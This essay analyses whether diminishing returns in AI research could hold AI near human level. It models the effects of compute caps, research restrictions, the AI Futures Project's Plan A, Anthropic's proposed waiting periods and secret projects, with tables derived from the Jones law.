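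A single jump above the trend cannot show whether the acceleration sustains itself. Epoch AI tested earlier data for acceleration by comparing a straight line with lines that change slope once and with curves that keep getting steeper. Only the steepening curves resemble self-sustaining acceleration. A new method such as reinforcement learning for reasoning can raise the slope once without making it keep rising.

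At twice the old speed, researchers use up the easier improvements twice as quickly, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. Cotra concludes that AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace, and that progress could compound very rapidly if it increases faster than that. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If Anthropic's pace falls back during 2027 even though its AI and its stock of chips keep improving, diminishing returns will probably have offset the extra labour.

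## What diminishing returns would do to a capability cap

Even if diminishing returns outweigh the labour that AI adds to research, progress would slow down gradually instead of stopping at a chosen level. AI could stay near human level for years in three ways:

- Progress stalls by itself, with no rule against going further.
- Governments cap computing power but let research on better algorithms continue.
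- Governments restrict the research too, with or without a limit on chips.

If the cap came from a stall in AI progress, diminishing returns would have to hold capability back almost by themselves. If it were a limit on computing power, diminishing returns would determine how soon better algorithms got around it. If it were a government restriction on research, they would affect how fast the remaining researchers could make progress, including any working in secret.

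### Progress that stalls by itself

AI progress could stall without a treaty or inspectors. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has so far depended on growing computing power, and that shortages of electricity or capital may limit that growth. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. But either shortage would probably only slow progress, and a new method could end a stall at any time.

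A stall would also have to come at a convenient level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that human level is not a natural stopping point. He described how fast a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

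The Jones law has the same form if each doubling of efficiency counts as an equal step in intelligence. E^λ then corresponds to optimisation power and A^β to recalcitrance. There is no reason to expect either term to change for the worse just as AI passes the best humans, and optimisation power may jump at about that point because AI begins to supply it. Bostrom thought AI was more likely to pass through the human range quickly than to linger there.

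Recalcitrance might still rise around human level, because AI has learned much of what it knows from human writing and experts' demonstrations. Chan and colleagues note that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for an AI that is better than they are. Reinforcement learning gets around this in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked quickly. The difficulty could be real in biology and other fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments, so AI might stall at roughly human level in some fields and not in others. In AI research, quick checks are often possible.

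### Ten more doublings

Suppose governments freeze the stock of chips when AI has just taken over all AI research, and the research continues. The Jones law gives a rough idea of how long the freeze would hold back efficiency. The figures that follow are derived from the law and are not a forecast.

When AI supplies the effort, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Writing q for that factor, and counting in units of the time that the first doubling takes, the total for n doublings is:

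total time = (q^n − 1) / (q − 1)

If governments also stop research effort from growing, for example by limiting the number of AI researchers, efficiency gains no longer add labour and q becomes 2^β. The table compares the two situations for ten doublings, with λ at 0.6. The values of r are Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for AI and the estimates for chess engines and the US economy.

| r | β | AI labour grows with efficiency | Research effort stays constant |
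|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 0.83 | 0.72 | 15 | 230 |
| 0.32 | 1.9 | 4,850 | 165,000 |

If the first doubling takes a month, about the starting pace in Forethought's model of retraining, the middle column comes to seven and a half months, 15 months and roughly 400 years. An r just below one would therefore do little to protect a cap, because efficiency would still increase a thousandfold in a little over a year, even as progress slowed.

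If r is 0.32, diminishing returns would almost be enough on their own to protect a cap, though not at first. The first three doublings would take only about nine months, and the first five just under five years.

A low r is also much better protection if it comes from ideas quickly getting harder to find than if it comes from a shortage of experiments. In the table, r falls to 0.32 because ideas get harder to find much faster. Ho and Whitfill's correction for a fixed stock of chips also lowers r to 0.32 for OpenAI, but it does so by dividing λ by three and leaving β unchanged. With a λ of 0.2 and a β of 0.625, ten doublings take only about 53 times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take four and a half years instead of 400.

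Holding research effort constant slows progress greatly even when r is above one. At an r of 1.2, ten doublings would take more than six years instead of seven and a half months. If governments kept AI out of the research altogether and the human workforce stayed the same size, the first doubling might take nine months, as it has in recent years, and all ten would take about 56 years. But keeping AI out would be very hard to enforce, because AI already writes most of the code at leading companies, and inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary programming.

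Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as depending on both algorithmic efficiency and training compute. They note that efficiency could accelerate while capability did not, for example if models were close to a ceiling. At their figure of 4.5 points per doubling, ten doublings would add 45 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about three years of progress at the recent pace. Nobody knows whether that would take AI from the level of top experts to superintelligence.

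A developer can also use a doubling of efficiency to build the same AI with half the computing power, and this is the greater threat to a limit on chips.

### How a limit on computing power erodes

If a treaty allows only a thousandth of the computing power that a forbidden system needs today, ten doublings of efficiency are enough to bring that system within the limit, because they multiply efficiency by 1,024.

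The falling price of AI shows how quickly such a margin could disappear. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's best model for the purpose cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the average.

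The average comes from five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Costs on these tests have fallen by about 47% every quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year, according to the longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026). *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues 2025) gives an earlier, lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models.

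The next table shows how long a fixed limit would last at each of these rates, assuming the computing power needed for a forbidden system fell as fast as the price. The 3.2-fold rate is Tadepalli's figure for models that anyone can download, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Yearly fall in what the system needs | Limit with a 100-fold margin | Limit with a 1,000-fold margin |
|---|---|---|
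| 3.2-fold | 4.0 years | 5.9 years |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

The bottom row probably exaggerates the problem. The 13-fold figure measures what customers pay to run a model, while most proposed limits apply to training. A freeze on chips would also stop the part of the fall in price that came from cheaper hardware and larger training budgets. Judging by the earlier study by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, efficiency would probably grow more slowly without growth in scale. The top row is a better guide if people do the research and the stock of chips is frozen. If AI did the research, the limit could fail sooner than any row suggests.

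If the cost of running AI keeps falling 13-fold a year, the chips a treaty permits could run 13 times as many human-level AI researchers after one year and 169 times as many after two. Each would still be within the cap, but together they could do far more research.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year. Suppose inspectors start by looking for unauthorised clusters of 100,000 chips. After three years, they would have to find clusters of about 3,000 chips at the 3.2-fold rate, or 46 at the 13-fold rate. A cluster of 46 chips could fit in an ordinary office.

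Even a fixed limit would be hard to agree on. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, predicts that caps on chips and robots would be the hardest part of a deal to negotiate, because the United States and China have no obvious way to divide them. Equal caps per person would reduce China's lead over the United States in robots, and the United States would object to caps based on what each country has when the deal is signed.

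Some critics doubt that limits on large data centres would be enough, because a small laboratory might discover a new way to reach superintelligence without much computing power. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter replies that this is unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but still calls it an important crux. That percentage describes the methods researchers have found while computing power was growing quickly. It is weaker evidence of what they would find if a treaty gave them years to look for methods that work on small machines.

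### Restricting research while adding chips

The AI Futures Project's plan in *AI 2040*, which its supporters call Plan A, would restrict progress in algorithms rather than freeze chips. The United States and China could keep building data centres, within limits. The deal has to include both countries because, *Introducing Plan A* warns, China would continue its own research if the United States slowed down alone.

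*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by a co-author of the plan, explains the reasoning. Better algorithms would leak to secret projects, while governments can guard chips. Extra chips would also let developers choose a safer but less efficient design. The essay calls this loss of efficiency a safety tax. For example, many current models reason in words that people can read, which makes them easier to monitor. Countries could ban models that reason in a form people cannot read, and make up for the lost efficiency with more computing power.

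Tom Davidson, who co-wrote several of the estimates of r, calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly switch them to research on more capable AI if the deal collapsed. A set of suggestions for further work on *Plan A* describes his objection and discusses a version of the plan that mainly limits chips instead of algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce.

Because AI researchers would duplicate some of each other's work, research would speed up by less than the stock of chips grew. Under the plan, chip production could grow up to fourfold a year. If the stock of chips grew that fast for five years, it would become 1,024 times as large. With a λ of 0.6, running 1,024 times as many AI researchers would make research 64 times as fast. That is still an enormous speedup, and it doesn't count the more capable models that developers could immediately train with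 the extra chips.

The plan addresses this by making the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its data centres there, so each would have a reason to destroy them before the other could seize them. It is hard to judge in advance whether a government would destroy a large part of its economy in a crisis.

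The strictest treaty proposals would limit both chips and research, possibly for decades. This would keep chips from building up and make the limit on computing power erode more slowly, but the world would give up more of AI's benefits while the treaty lasted.

### Smaller workforces and secret projects

If researchers waste a lot of effort duplicating each other's work, cutting the workforce reduces progress by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of researchers, because a smaller group wastes a smaller share of its effort. For the same reason, a small secret project falls behind by less than its size suggests.

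| λ | Speed after a tenfold cut in effort | Cut in effort needed to slow progress tenfold | Speed of a secret project with 1% of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50% | 2,200-fold | 25% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 46-fold | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 10-fold | 1% |

Chan and colleagues expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. With a λ of 0.6, having a tenth as many researchers would make progress a quarter as fast, while having them work at a tenth of the speed would make it a tenth as fast, provided that their experiments slowed down as well. A rule that slows each step of the research, such as a required review before every large experiment, could therefore slow progress more than one that cuts staff by the same proportion.

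*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. At a λ of 0.6, 0.5% of the effort gives about 4% of the speed. This supports the claim in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

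But a treaty that restricts research also slows the open projects. If it cut their effort to a tenth, they would progress at a quarter of full speed, only about six times as fast as the secret project. If it stopped them completely, only the secret project would make progress.

The secret project would not be slow by the standards of 2026 either. One percent of the 20 million AI researchers that OpenAI's computing power could support is 200,000, or 50 times the staff of a company with 4,000 researchers. If only labour mattered, a λ of 0.6 would make the project about ten times as fast as that company. But it would have few chips for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Davidson and Houlden assume, 50 times the labour and a hundredth of the chips would make it about 80% as fast.

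So a secret project with those resources could keep improving AI about as fast as a leading company did before automation. Even a slowly growing lead would be a serious problem for a cap meant to last decades. For a cap of a few years, the starting gap in chips would probably matter more.

A secret project could also copy the open ones. Under Plan A, training code and algorithms would be published so that outsiders could check how safe they are. The essay estimates that secret projects could use 38% of all progress under this policy, compared with 7% if governments kept algorithms as secure as possible. The author still prefers openness because, with that much security, the outside world would learn almost nothing about safety from the companies. Overall, the author puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the others to act, at about 20%.

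### Waiting periods instead of a cap

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large and that developers can build it safely. He instead wants laws that slow frontier AI development, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

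The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company could not use a new frontier model to help develop stronger ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for now and may lengthen the wait. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027.

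A waiting period delays the feedback from better AI to faster research, though older models can continue the work in the meantime. Suppose that AI does all the research and would double its efficiency every month without a wait. With a 60-day wait, the models doing the research would be about two doublings behind, so they would supply only a quarter of the effort. With a λ of 0.6, progress would fall to 44% of its former speed. But at that slower pace, the models would be less than two doublings behind after 60 days, so progress would settle at about 39% slower than it would have been without a wait.

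The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

| Doubling time without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2% slower | 8% slower | 11% slower |
| 1 month | 15% slower | 39% slower | 48% slower |
| 1 week | 40% slower | 68% slower | 74% slower |

A fixed wait would thus hardly slow progress at the recent pace, especially while people still do part of the research. It would slow an explosion much more, which is when slowing down would be most valuable. It would also prevent growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, for the same reason that Ord's minimum generation time does. A waiting period is therefore a sensible way to slow progress, but it doesn't cap capability, and AI would still pass human level under any of these waits.

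The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants companies to stop rather than slow down, finds Anthropic's version far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, the length Amodei recommends for the law, could add 12 to 18 months.

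Many supporters of pacing do not want a cap. In an exchange reproduced in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball, who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" open letter, says that most signatories Ball knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. That proposal would be compatible with nearly any value of r, since it only requires progress to be slow enough for people to keep up.

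### How long alignment research would need

How long a cap has to last depends on how fast alignment research can progress. That research probably has diminishing returns too, though nobody has measured λ or β for it.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that solving the science of alignment well enough to avoid the worst outcomes might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed. The table shows how long that would take if AI made the alignment workforce a thousand times as large but thought no faster than people do.

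| λ | 100 years of human-speed progress | 1,000 years of human-speed progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 years | 126 years |
| 0.6 | 19 months | 16 years |
| 1 | 5 weeks | 1 year |

The duplication of work that would slow an intelligence explosion could therefore also extend a plateau from months to decades. Faster thinking would help more than extra copies, as it does in capability research. AI researchers that think a hundred times as fast as people could in principle do a thousand years of research in ten, without any increase in their number. But experiments would not speed up as much, and neither would the people who have to decide whether to trust the results.

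Returns might diminish more slowly in alignment research than in capability research, because the field is younger and smaller and so may have more easy discoveries left. But its results are harder to check. Researchers can tell that an idea for faster training has failed when the run is slower, whereas a bad alignment idea may look successful until a system is powerful enough to cause harm.

A strict research cap would also stop the alignment workforce from growing, unless governments gave it more chips, because AI researchers could not become more capable or run on less compute. Letting efficiency rise would provide more alignment researchers but would also erode the cap.

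This is why the essay argues that the length of a slowdown is a poor measure of its value. The author would rather have five years with capable AI doing safety research on the kinds of systems that matter than ten years at a low level of capability. Research on one kind of AI may not apply to the next. Someone who paused AI before 2017 to study safety might have had to discard most of that work when the Transformer arrived.

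The author estimates that a ten-year slowdown would give a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well, and a 50% chance if they only impose harsh limits on computing power, with no exception for safety research. With no slowdown, the estimate is 20%. These are one supporter's guesses, and 95% looks very optimistic next to the same team's other estimates. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. They also report that the team that wrote the plan sees only a 5 to 20% chance that anything like it will happen.

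A longer plateau is also more likely to fail before it ends. The essay cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the slowdown would have a 71% chance of lasting five years and a 33% chance of lasting 16. With a λ of 0.6, a thousand years of alignment progress would take 16 years. The author considers such a breakdown a larger risk than secret projects, and a reason to prefer a managed slowdown to a complete halt.
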